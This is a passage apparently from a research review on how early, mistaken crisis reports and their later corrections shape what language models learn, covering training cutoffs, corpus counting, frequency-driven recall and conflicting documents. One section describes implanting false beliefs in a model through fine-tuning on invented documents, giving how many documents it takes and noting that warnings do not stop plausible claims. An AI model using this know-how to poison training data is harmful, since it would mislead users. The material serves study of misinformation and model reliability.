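| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 (partial), December 2024 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | Li and colleagues |
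| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |

These dates show how recent a model's knowledge is, but the model may fit an older version of a text best. A model trained on RedPajama's corpus could have information about events of 2022 and still fit the 2019 version of Wikipedia best.

The two results for Llama 3.3 are more than two years apart. The different methods may explain part of the gap, but the amount of coverage probably does too. On average, ten outlets had reported each story that Pęzik and colleagues selected, whereas the exchange rate in a particular month attracts little comment. If coverage does contribute, a model can learn the main events of a year without learning its minor details. That matters for crises because early errors in minor details also seem the least likely to be corrected.

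Claude Sonnet 4's average score, out of a maximum of 2, dropped twice, from 1.25 for events before February 2023 to 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and then to 0.05 for later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its developer updated an older model with a limited amount of newer text. The model declined to answer nearly half of the questions about the middle period, so some of the first drop may reflect refusals rather than missing knowledge.

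Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, give a reason for caution about measures like perplexity. They tested a related score, based on the 20 per cent of tokens to which a model assigned the lowest probability, on documents from the US Federal Reserve. Across the whole set, the score mainly separated documents by period and type. Among documents of the same type and year, it could not reliably distinguish the ones they had found in the model's corpus from the rest. *Dated Data* is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares versions of the same page and checks the result by counting copies in the corpus. When a corpus is closed, that check is impossible, so an effective cutoff based on perplexity deserves less confidence.

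### How the training cutoff truncates coverage

A corpus that ends a few weeks after a disaster can contain little about it beyond the first reports, while one that ends years later may also contain coverage of trials, inquiries and anniversaries, and a revised encyclopedia entry.

In the bridge example, suppose that all 800 documents giving the toll as twelve appeared in the first month and all 200 giving it as seven came later. A corpus that ended after that month would contain only the wrong toll. A corpus that included all 1,000 documents would have the original 4 to 1 ratio of wrong to right. If journalists and historians then wrote another 1,000 documents with the right toll, a later corpus would have 1,200 documents for seven and 800 for twelve, so most would be right even though nobody had deleted the mistaken reports.

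A corpus that ended in November 2021 would not include WHO's first use of the word "airborne" for COVID-19, which came a few weeks later.

The facts a model is most likely to learn wrong seem to be those from the last months before its cutoff, so they change with each new model. An error about a 2024 event may appear in most accounts of the event in the corpus of a model trained that year, but only a minority in its successor's corpus. Newer corpora won't correct an error about an obscure event that nobody writes about again.

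The latest months may also be too thinly covered for a model to learn much about them. Anthropic collected training data for Claude Haiku 4.5 until July 2025, but Li and colleagues found that its accuracy on financial questions had already dropped from 37.0 per cent for January to 27.2 per cent for February, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The date of the drop is uncertain, because resampling the questions moved it anywhere from July 2024 to April 2025. With Haiku 5.5 the decline was gradual, starting in October 2025 and ending in June 2026. Fewer documents about recent months would explain both patterns, although other differences in the training data could too. A major disaster attracts far more coverage than most financial news, so a model might still learn the first reported death toll.

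None of these studies compares early and later coverage of the same event. The argument that a later cutoff helps the correction is based on the order in which people write about a crisis, and no experiment has tested that argument directly.

### Counting the versions in an open corpus

One could test premise 2 directly by counting how many documents in a training corpus assert the early claim and how many assert the corrected one. None of the studies described here has done this, but the tools to do it exist.

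Arunkumar and colleagues searched the main pretraining corpus of OLMo 2, a successor to the open model OLMo, for statements and minutes of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. From each document they took up to three 14-word passages that had not appeared in any earlier document from the committee, and counted exact matches in the corpus. They found 68 per cent of the documents released up to 2021 and none of those released from 2023 onwards. The last one they found was the statement of 2 November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff.

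The corpus contained 183 of the 189 statements released up to 2022 but only 69 of the 183 sets of minutes. The committee now publishes a short statement when it meets and the longer minutes about three weeks later. So the first text about an event can be far better represented than a fuller one that follows. The minutes do not correct the statement, so this is not a case of an error outlasting its correction. News articles that quoted the statements may account for much of the difference in coverage, because quotations also counted as matches.

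For news, Lazzaroni and colleagues have indexed 1.36 billion CC-News articles from August 2016 to April 2026. A search for an exact phrase takes a few milliseconds, and users can restrict it to a particular month. The index keeps duplicates, so it can show how often outlets reprinted a story. The mistaken figure of 4,100 Americans left in Afghanistan in 2021 would be a suitable test case, because the number is distinctive and the archive covers that year. A researcher could:

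1. list the phrases that express the early claim and those that express the correction;
2. count the matching articles month by month, with and without reprinted copies;
3. read a sample of the matches, because an article that says the figure was wrong will often repeat it;
4. run the same searches on a finished training corpus, such as OLMo 2's.

The last step matters because CC-News contains raw text, which developers filter before training on it. If mistaken articles outnumbered corrections by 4 to 1 in the archive and by 2 to 1 in the finished corpus, the filtering would have halved the imbalance.

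A second method would adapt the approach in *Dated Data* to journalism. Researchers could take articles in the *NewsEdits* collection with a known factual correction and search a training corpus for passages that occur only in the first version or only in the corrected one. The results would show directly whether overwriting an article keeps its early errors out of the corpus or whether copies preserve them.

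Both methods would be easier if corpora included better records. Idahl and colleagues reduced their collection of academic web pages from 786 million texts to 111 million by removing exact duplicates. They recorded when and where each text had appeared and linked it to any different text found at the same address. With similar records for a news corpus, researchers could follow a story through its versions even after duplicates were removed.

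Phrase searches are also biased, because they miss claims made in other words. In the Boston tweets about the girl who supposedly died running the marathon, corrections used more varied language than the rumour did. If the same is true of news articles, a search for fixed phrases will find a larger share of the mistaken reports than of the corrections and exaggerate the imbalance between them. Having people or a language model classify every article about the event would avoid this but cost more.

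## How repetition affects what a model can recall

The number of documents behind each version of a story matters only if it changes what a model learns. Under Premise 3, it does. The premise combines two claims. The first is that a model recalls a fact better when the fact appears more often in its training data. The second is that when two versions conflict, the model recalls the more frequent one. Researchers have tested the first, simpler claim many times, mostly on facts with a single accepted answer.

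### Counting the documents behind an answer

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to general-knowledge questions with the number of training documents that could have supplied the answers. It used models with public training text, the largest of which was BLOOM-176B, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters.

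Nobody can read hundreds of gigabytes of text, so they counted by program:

1. An entity linker, a program that recognises named people, places and things, recorded which of them each document mentioned.
2. The same program found the entities in each question and its accepted answers. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?" these are Dante and Florence.
3. The researchers counted the documents that mentioned both, and called these the relevant documents.

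On TriviaQA, a large set of quiz questions, BLOOM-176B's accuracy slightly more than doubled, from 25 per cent for questions with about 10 relevant documents to above 55 per cent for those with 10,000. Model size also mattered, since on questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as a version with 560 million parameters.

People who had the source text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder.

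To test whether relevant documents in the training data improve recall, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a corpus filtered from Common Crawl. They then grouped TriviaQA questions by their number of relevant documents, took 100 questions from each group, and deleted every document relevant to them. This removed about 30 per cent of the corpus, and they trained the same kind of model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on those with few, which the first model also answered badly. The second model trained for 30 per cent fewer steps, which may explain a small part of the drop.

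These counts come from open corpora, but they are probably informative about closed ones too. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the TriviaQA questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five separately built corpora. The rankings correlated at 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact that is rare in one large collection of English text tends to be rare in the others.

### Changing what a model reads

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made smaller, more precise changes to training data than deleting 30 per cent of a corpus. They used versions of OLMo 2 with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and looked for the moment when a model began to complete a fact such as "The capital city of France is" correctly and consistently. They then returned the model to its state shortly before that moment, replaced some of the documents that came next in training, and repeated that stretch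 of training. They ran each condition five times because even identical runs gave slightly different results.

Replacing the documents that mentioned both a fact's subject and its answer, which made up 0.5 to 4.7 per cent of the text, lowered accuracy on those facts, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always picking the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either the subject or the answer, which was 17 to 44 per cent of the text. When they instead moved relevant documents to earlier in training, accuracy rose, but not to 100 per cent.

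Repetition therefore causes learning, but the documents that contain both the subject and the answer account for only part of it. The rest may come from documents the model was trained on earlier, or from chains of documents that connect the two indirectly. A count of the articles that state a death toll would miss this other text.

All of these interventions took place very early in pretraining. Their results may still hold later, since *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* reports that the link between frequency and recall appears early and grows stronger.

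### How many exposures a fact needs

Training on a document once has a measurable but very small effect on a model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which OLMo 2 trained once on each of 4,832 documents it had not seen before. The researchers paired each one with a document held out of training. In 85 per cent of pairs, the model's predictions improved more on the document it had trained on. The average advantage was 0.022 on the logarithmic scale of the training loss, which makes each token about 2 per cent more probable, raising a probability of 0.50 to about 0.51. This shows familiarity with the document's wording, which is not enough to answer questions about its contents.

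For recall itself, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models on the same five billion tokens of Wikipedia. They used four architectures in two sizes. GPT2 and LLAMA are transformers, the design behind most chatbots, while xLSTM and MAMBA2 process text in other ways. An exposure was any sentence that contained both the subject and the answer. The researchers then gave the models a multiple-choice test and fitted a curve to the results:

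P(correct) = 1 − (L₀ + x₀ / (1 + x)^α)

Here x is the number of exposures, L₀ is the error that no amount of exposure removes, and x₀ sets the error at zero exposures. The exponent α measures how fast a model learns. The best fit had L₀ = 0 and x₀ = 0.88, so a model that had never been exposed to a fact would still choose correctly 12 per cent of the time. Solving the formula for a probability of one half gives the last column below.

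| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, facts with fewer than 1,024 exposures | Accuracy, facts with 1,024 or more | Exposures for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLAMA | 360 million | 32.7% | 85.4% | about 110 |
| MAMBA2 | 432 million | 30.5% | 81.4% | about 210 |
| xLSTM | 406 million | 29.0% | 82.2% | about 280 |
| GPT2 | 355 million | 28.6% | 87.5% | about 320 |

The benefit of each additional exposure falls quickly. For the LLAMA model in the table, the first 10 exposures raise the chance of a correct answer from 12 to 34 per cent. The next 90 raise it to 49 per cent, and the 900 after that to 62 per cent. However, the curve fits common facts badly, giving 71 per cent at 10,000 exposures when the model scored 85.4 per cent on all facts with at least 1,024. The 50 per cent estimates are also specific to very small models.

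Slocum and colleagues measured how much text it takes to give a false belief to a model that has already been trained. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on between 500 and 40,000 invented documents that supported one false claim. The model usually began to adopt the claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. This is far more than the hundred or so sentences in the LLAMA estimate, but many of the claims contradicted something the model had already learned, and the fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added parameters. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents many times worked about as well as using new ones. Reprints of a wire story may therefore reinforce a claim much as independent articles do.

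Evidence from larger models is less direct. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from very broad to very narrow. An automated system compared the 8,913 references it received with library catalogues and scored their titles, authors, dates and other details from 0 to 1. For 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the researchers fitted

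quality = σ(a log₁₀ P + b log₁₀ S + c),

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. These two quantities explained 60 per cent of the variation in quality. In the middle of the curve, ten times as many works on a topic raised quality by about 0.08. Ten times as many parameters raised it by about 0.22 among the Llama models.

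Smith and colleagues suggest that a network stores more facts than it has separate directions for, so the facts interfere with one another. Repetition strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger network has less interference. However, S does not isolate the effect of repetition, because a topic with more papers also has more facts to learn, as the paper acknowledges, and the number of papers only approximates the amount of training text.

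The effect of frequency may also level off in models trained on enough text. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. If models store frequent facts more firmly, they should answer with the true capital more often for countries that people write about a lot. This was true of 17 of the 31 models, but not of Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B.

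Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations. The Qwen3 models trained on 36 trillion tokens, against 300 billion for the older Pythia models, so even obscure countries may have appeared often enough in Qwen3's training data. Alternatively, the frequency estimates, which come from a general list of word frequencies, may not match that data. There may also be a simpler explanation. With the standard wording, Qwen3-14B gave the true capital in 0.0 per cent of cases and Qwen3-32B in 2.1 per cent, which left almost no variation for frequency to explain. With the wording "Of course, the capital of Poland is", both models gave the true capital about 95 per cent of the time.

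### Mentions and assertions

Most of these studies count how often a subject and an answer appear together, whereas claim frequency counts only assertions. When Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 relevant documents, 33 per cent contained enough information to answer the question and another 27 per cent contained some. The other 40 per cent only mentioned both entities.

For quiz questions this mostly adds noise, because few articles deny that Dante was born in Florence. But many corrections repeat the error in order to deny it. In the bridge example, suppose 150 of the 200 corrections say seven people died, "not twelve, as first reported". The bridge and the number twelve then appear together in 950 documents instead of 800, and the ratio between the two figures rises from 4:1 to 4.75:1 without any new false claims.

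Which of these ratios matters depends on what a model learns from a sentence. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, investigated this with invented facts, for example that the capital of Andoria is Copperton. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma models on plain statements of the facts, each in ten different wordings, and then calculated two ratios:

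comparison ratio = P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / P(another city | the same words)

negation ratio = P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

A model that had learned the fact should score well above 1 on both ratios. Models trained on plain statements had a high comparison ratio but a negation ratio close to 1. They had learned to associate Copperton with Andoria, but they were about as likely to produce it after "is not" as after "is".

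A second set of texts stated the same facts indirectly. For example, a passage might assign each of several cities a colour and then identify the capital as the green one, so that no city name appears with the country more often than the others. Models trained on these passages did well on both ratios. In other tests, both versions of Llama 3 8B answered every direct question correctly, but on questions that required combining two facts, the version trained on plain statements scored 39 per cent and the version trained on indirect statements scored 93 per cent.

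This suggests that co-occurrence counts may predict simple recall better than claim frequency does, at least when a model learns from plain statements. But the experiment used only 20 pairs of facts, and coverage of a real disaster is much more varied. The training text also contained no denials, so the models couldn't learn from it what a denial of these facts looks like.

Models trained on ordinary text show signs of the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models named Toronto as the capital of Canada because "Toronto" appears with "Canada" more often than "Ottawa" does.

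Even the frequency of a single name in the training data can influence a model's answer. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch and asked them questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models tended to choose whichever country appeared more often in their training data. This tendency became much weaker when the researchers made all countries appear about equally often, which showed that the differences in frequency were causing it. The tendency faded as training went on but never disappeared. The researchers found the same early preference in OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters.

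Repetition could affect what a model recalls about a person wrongly accused in a crisis. Most later tweets about Sunil Tripathi corrected the false accusation against him, but each correction again mentioned him alongside the Boston bombing.

### Training on denials

To find out what a model learns from denials, Kassner and Schütze (2019) trained BERT on them in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*. BERT is an early language model that fills in missing words, and the standard version mostly ignored negation. Its top choice to complete both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" was "fly".

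They then trained BERT from scratch on an artificial corpus with as many negative sentences as positive ones. The sentences described 200 invented subjects with pairs of opposites, so a subject that was good could also be described as not bad. For 30 per cent of the subjects, the researchers left out either the positive or the negative sentences. BERT completed about 90 per cent of the sentences it had seen, whether positive or negative, but only about 20 per cent of those left out. It had learned "is not bad" as a separate sentence, which did little to help it conclude "is good".

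BERT could do better with different training. When Kassner and Schütze fine-tuned it to label sentences as true or false, it labelled every new sentence correctly. In *Understanding by Understanding Not* (2021), an extra training objective designed for negation cut BERT's error rate on negated statements to below 4 per cent without harming its answers to ordinary ones. The weakness therefore seems to come from learning only by predicting words, which is also how today's models are pretrained. BERT is much smaller than those models, so the effect may not be the same size in them.

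In more recent work with Llama 3.3 70B, Slocum and colleagues repeated their experiment with a warning at the top of every invented document. One version said that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts. The warnings weakened belief in absurd claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones, even though the model recognised the documents as false when asked about them directly. However, training did not implant the claims when the researchers used chats instead of documents and told the model to pretend that the false facts were true.

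This result is discouraging because a wrong death toll is a plausible claim. It applies most directly to an old report that stays online under a warning, like WHO's brief of March 2020. A model may learn the outdated content even if the warning reaches the corpus. A newly written correction usually mentions the error once and then gives the settled facts, so it is less like Slocum and colleagues' documents, which supported the false claim for about 500 tokens after a brief warning.

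Models handle denials better in a prompt than in training data. Fouilhé and colleagues changed false statements about capitals in their prompts from "is" to "is not". This made little difference to the smallest Pythia model, with 160 million parameters, but the largest, with 12 billion, became 42 percentage points less likely to prefer the false capital. A model that handles a denial correctly in its prompt may still learn the wrong thing from the same sentence in training.

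None of these experiments used realistic news corrections, which deny one figure and assert another in the same sentence. Training on "Seven people died, not twelve" might strengthen a model's recall of both numbers, and it is unclear how much it would strengthen each.

### Facts without a rival

In the recall studies, researchers counted the documents that supported the accepted answer, but not those that supported any particular wrong answer. A low score on rare facts shows that the model failed to learn them, but it doesn't show that the model learned a competing version.

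For an obscure event, the total number of documents may matter more than the balance between reports and corrections. If a corpus contains eight reports that give the wrong figure for a small accident and two corrections, a model may learn neither figure and guess. BLOOM-176B got three quarters of questions wrong when its training data contained about ten relevant documents.

The bridge collapse had much more coverage. Counting each document as one exposure, the curve for the LLAMA model gives a 61 per cent chance of recalling a fact with 800 exposures and 53 per cent for one with 200. If only one of the death tolls appeared in the corpus, the model would have a reasonable chance of learning it, and four times the exposures would add only eight percentage points. But a model trained on all 1,000 documents is exposed to both figures, and only one can be its most probable answer.

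## What a model learns when its documents disagree

When documents disagree about a fact, a model has to divide its probability between the versions. The simplest expectation is frequency matching, in which each version's probability equals its share of the training documents. In the bridge example, that means 80 per cent for "twelve" and 20 per cent for "seven".

If a chatbot picks each answer at random according to these probabilities, about 80 users in 100 get "twelve" and the other 20 get "seven". If it always outputs its most likely answer, all 100 get "twelve", even though a fifth of the documents are corrections that say "seven".

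### Why a model might match frequencies

The training objective favours frequency matching. Suppose that every document reads "The collapse killed", followed by one of the two numbers, and that the model gives "twelve" the probability p and "seven" the probability 1 − p. Over the 1,000 documents,

loss = −800 log p − 200 log(1 − p).

The loss is lowest at p = 0.8, where it averages 0.50 per document. The average is 0.69 at p = 0.5, and it reaches 0.93 at p = 0.99 because each of the 200 corrections then adds 4.6 to the total loss. A model that fits this corpus as well as possible therefore assigns some probability to the minority version.

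Experiments on small models broadly support this. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) continued the pretraining of four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on short biographies of fictional people. For 1,000 of these people, the corpus included two biographies that disagreed about the person's university or employer. For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy of each model without the conflicting biographies.

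Pham and colleagues then estimated what each model would predict at every layer, or stage of the network's computation. In GPT-2 XL, both copies became more certain up to layer 40 of 48. After that, the copy trained without conflicting documents became even more certain, while the other copy's entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, rose towards 1. If the paper measures entropy in bits, 1 is the value for an even split between two answers, which frequency matching predicts when one document supports each. The researchers did not test uneven splits.

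Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, varied the proportion of false texts, but used facts that the models already knew, such as the capital of France. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts of which 10, 50, 90 or 100 per cent gave a false answer. The models gave the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time when 10 per cent of the texts were false, 27 to 33 per cent when 50 per cent were, and over 55 per cent when 90 per cent or more were.

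These rates look low partly because 25 to 35 per cent of the responses typically matched neither version. When the documents were evenly split, the false answer made up between 36 and 51 per cent of the responses that did match one. Earlier knowledge may explain the rest of the shortfall. A model has no earlier knowledge of a new disaster, so it would have less to counter a mistaken first report.

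### Scattered errors and uniform errors

The bridge example has only one wrong toll. In a real crisis the mistaken reports may contradict each other as well as the truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether that matters, using mathematics, where a program can generate and check the answers:

1. The program wrote 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with worked solutions in English.
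2. Each problem appeared twice in the corpus, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.
3. In one corpus the errors were scattered, because the program made a random mistake in each wrong solution. In another they were uniform, because a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem. One such rule expands a(b + c) as ab + c.
4. Krestnikov trained models with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters on these corpora from scratch, so they had no other source of mathematical knowledge.

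The usual test of such a model compares the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution and counts how often the correct one is more probable. This test is misleading when errors are scattered. Suppose half the training solutions to a kind of problem are correct and the other half are split equally among ten wrong forms. A model that matches these frequencies gives the correct solution 50 per cent and each wrong form 5 per cent, so the correct solution is more probable in every comparison even though the model puts half its probability on errors.

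Krestnikov therefore used a different measure:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false))

The sum covers every wrong solution the program could have produced for the problem, an average of 12 per problem. A frequency-matching model scores exactly 50 per cent, however many forms the errors take.

| Parameters | Pairs won by the correct solution, scattered errors | Correct share, scattered errors | Correct share, one false rule |
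|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

The last column covers only problems whose correct and false solutions were the same length, because shorter text tends to get a higher probability regardless of content.

At 86 million parameters, scattered errors lost about nine percentage points to the correct solutions, while the false rule lost almost nothing. The pairwise score makes the first loss look about four times as large. The smaller models' low shares are hard to interpret because these models put a lot of probability on solutions that never occurred in their corpus. In a related test, a model with 3.5 million parameters gave the correct solution only 64.1 per cent of the probability, even after training on a corpus without errors.

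An earlier version of the paper relied on pairwise scores. When Krestnikov replaced one false rule with two, the correct solution's win rate rose from 47 to 79 per cent of pairs, but the correct share barely changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 per cent. The current version withdraws the claim that the higher win rate showed a preference for truth.

The contrast between scattered and uniform errors also appeared in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The correct share was 54.5 to 56.8 per cent against scattered errors and 49.3 to 50.7 per cent against a false rule. When the wrong answer varied but depended on a single digit visible in the problem, the correct share fell to between 43 and 45 per cent. Errors that a model can predict therefore seem to keep more of their probability than errors it can't. An exception was a simple false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication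 in each problem. It lost probability to the correct answer even though it was perfectly consistent, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this result.

In the results so far, correct and false solutions were equally common. When the false rule produced 60 per cent of the solutions, the model gave the false answer the higher probability in 72 per cent of pairs, and at 80 per cent it did so in 90 per cent of pairs. The pairwise score is fair here because the false rule gives only one false answer per problem. A model that matched the frequencies exactly would have favoured the false answer in every pair at both ratios, so these models, which had only 3.5 million parameters, followed frequency roughly.

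In another test, each problem had one correct solution and four different errors. The correct solution would get 20 per cent if a model matched frequencies. It got 36 per cent from a model with 86 million parameters, or 31 per cent on problems where all solutions were the same length.

All these models are far smaller than those behind current chatbots, and Krestnikov makes no claims about the larger ones. The runs above one billion parameters used only two random starting points per condition and covered less than half of their corpus. A test on Wikipedia text gave a similar result for uniform errors. When every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo" in half of the paragraphs, the models did not favour the true versions. The scattered errors in that test had too many possible forms to measure.

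Mathematics also differs from news because all correct solutions follow the same rules, so a model that learns them from one problem can predict the answer to another. Coverage of other disasters doesn't help a model predict that a death toll is seven rather than twelve, so the nine-point advantage of correct solutions over scattered errors might not exist for tolls.

### Five wrong tolls instead of one

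Scattered errors should still do less harm in a crisis than a single repeated error, because each wrong answer is less likely to become the model's most probable one. If the 800 early reports of the bridge collapse were split evenly among five wrong death tolls, each toll would appear in only 160 reports.

| Death toll | Documents, one wrong toll | Probability | Documents, five wrong tolls | Probability |
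|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven (correct) | 200 | 20% | 200 | 20% |
| Twelve | 800 | 80% | 160 | 16% |
| Each of four other wrong tolls | 0 | 0% | 160 | 16% |

The probabilities assume that the model matches the frequencies in its corpus. There are as many mistaken documents as before, and they still outnumber the corrections by 4 to 1. But seven is now the most likely single answer, so a model that always outputs its most likely answer gets the toll right every time.

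With the split, a chatbot that picks its answers at random according to their probabilities would still give four users in five a wrong toll, although those users would no longer all get the same wrong one.

The lead is also narrow. If twelve appeared in 201 of the early reports instead of 160, it would overtake seven. In general, if mistaken documents outnumber corrections by r to 1 and are spread evenly over k wrong versions, the correct version leads only when k is greater than r. The ratio of wrong to right documents is therefore not enough to predict what a model will believe, because the result depends on how many documents share the most common wrong version.

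A single error repeated everywhere is thus more dangerous than many conflicting ones, and copying produces this kind of error. Hundreds of websites publish the same figure from one wire story. Shahanaghi's copycat effect, in which outlets publish a claim because a rival has published it, would have the same result. Users who wrongly identified Sunil Tripathi as a Boston bomber all repeated the same error. Casualty counts may vary more, because they change by the hour and hospitals, police and witnesses can each give a different number. None of the studies discussed so far measured how often mistaken reports of the same crisis agree.

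Reports can disagree about a number and still share a false story. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 for allegedly lighting fires deliberately. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained separate copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the posts, on corrected versions, or on neutral text. They then asked the models for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson.

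The models mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers after training on the false posts, 3 of 36 after the corrected posts, and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the number 183, while others gave 133, 13 or 18.

The researchers then wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that described the correct number, 24, as "arrests for arson" led to false claims of arson arrests in 58 per cent of responses. Passages that gave 183 but described the charges correctly led to no such claims. A model can therefore learn a false account of a crisis from reports whose numbers are right, and presumably also from reports whose numbers contradict each other. If the five wrong tolls for the bridge all came with the same mistaken cause, the disagreement over the toll would not weaken the model's belief about the cause. The experiment covered one group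 of claims, with three training runs per condition.

### A preference for careful writing

Frequency matching gives every document equal weight. But a model might learn more from some documents than from others, in which case a minority of corrections could outweigh a majority of errors.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested this with 1,000 fictional people. For each person they invented two conflicting sets of facts, covering date and place of birth, university, subject of study and employer. They wrote five texts giving one set in one style and five giving the other set in a different style, and fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on all of them. They measured how often the model gave the facts from one style a higher probability than the conflicting facts from the other. A model with no preference would score 50 per cent.

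| Style favoured | Compared with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9% |
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report | Novel | 61.8% |
| Scientific report | Social media | 59.1% |
| Correct spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% |

The model preferred newspaper facts over those from novels even when the test sentences imitated a novel, so it was not simply matching the style of the test sentences. The preference varied by type of fact. When newspapers and social media disagreed, the model chose the newspaper version 77.6 per cent of the time for dates of birth but only 52.5 per cent for employers. Other models showed similar preferences, including two trained mainly for Chinese. In the Pythia family, larger models had a stronger preference for newspaper style.

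This could help against rumours on social media if newspapers publish the corrections. It would do little about a mistaken wire story, which is as formal and well spelt as the article that corrects it. Newspaper and scientific styles scored almost equally against each other, at 50.3 per cent, so an official inquiry's report may gain nothing from its style either.

Li and colleagues suggest that models learn these preferences because some kinds of text agree more often with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they attributed the conflicting texts to two groups of invented newspapers. For some of the fictional people, they added texts that mostly supported the first group. They then tested the model on other fictional people, about whom the two groups disagreed and they had added no texts.

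When the supporting texts were evenly divided, the model had almost no preference. The more they favoured one group, the more often the model preferred that group's facts about the other people. It could also learn to prefer one range of a fictional newspaper's volume numbers over another, although this required it to tell whether a number was above or below 1,000. The researchers reversed the preference for newspapers over novels by adding nine texts that agreed with the novel for each one that agreed with the newspaper.

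Agreement with the majority is a useful guide to truth only when the majority is usually right, which is probably the case for most facts in a large corpus. But widespread copying would make a news agency look consistent with other sources even when it is wrong. A source such as a fact-checking site could look inconsistent because it often contradicts popular claims. Both are inferences from an experiment with synthetic biographies. The paper tested the effect in fine-tuning rather than in pretraining from scratch, and did not test whether good style can outweigh being outnumbered 4 to 1.

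### Trust in sources learned during training

An earlier experiment looked at sources alone, without differences in style. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of famous people with random strings and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages.

In the first stage, the model read definitions that linked random strings to people, along with questions and answers about those strings. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the other never did. In the second stage, the model read new definitions under both tags, without questions and answers. In testing, it answered more questions correctly about strings defined under the reliable tag than about strings defined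 under the other. It had absorbed more from the source that had been right in the first stage, although nothing in the second stage showed which source was right.

The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 repetitions. It first became noticeable at one billion parameters, grew with model size, and was larger when the tag was a more reliable sign of accuracy. However, in a test that asked directly for the person's name, definitions under a tag new to the model worked better than those under the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this.

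*Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that random junk text in pretraining data reduces how much knowledge a model stores, and that putting a special token at the start of useful documents reduces this loss. It suggests adding a domain name such as wikipedia.org to every document, because models can learn which domains are rich in knowledge without being told.

*Beyond URLs* (2025) found that models given web addresses or detailed quality scores with each document needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. Coarse labels made no noticeable difference. The faster learning may not involve trust in sources, since *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) got similar results from labels that gave a document's topic instead of its source. It suggests that models may learn to prioritise useful sources, or that the labels may simply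 help them organise what they learn, without any knowledge of quality. Neither paper gives evidence on which of two conflicting claims a model adopts.

Trust in sources is also less useful for crisis reporting because the same newspaper often publishes both the mistaken first report and the correction. Trusting the newspaper doesn't help a model favor one over the other. Trust would help more when the two come from different sources, as when an official inquiry corrects a claim that began on social media. A model might learn that an outlet's later reports agree better with the rest of the corpus than its earlier ones, much as the model in *Formality is Favored* learned to use volume numbers, but nobody has shown that models do this with real news.

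### Conflict that remains inside a model

If a model keeps both versions of a fact, its answers should vary more than they do for an undisputed fact. Marjanović and colleagues looked for this variation with DYNAMICQA, a dataset of 2,500 questions about static facts, 2,495 about temporal facts (those edited more than once in Wikidata), and 694 about disputable facts. They found the disputable facts by searching controversial Wikipedia articles for words that one editor had changed and another had changed back.

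Their measure of conflict was *semantic entropy*, which reflects how much a model's answers vary in meaning. They sampled ten answers to each question and used another model to group answers that meant the same thing. For V groups,
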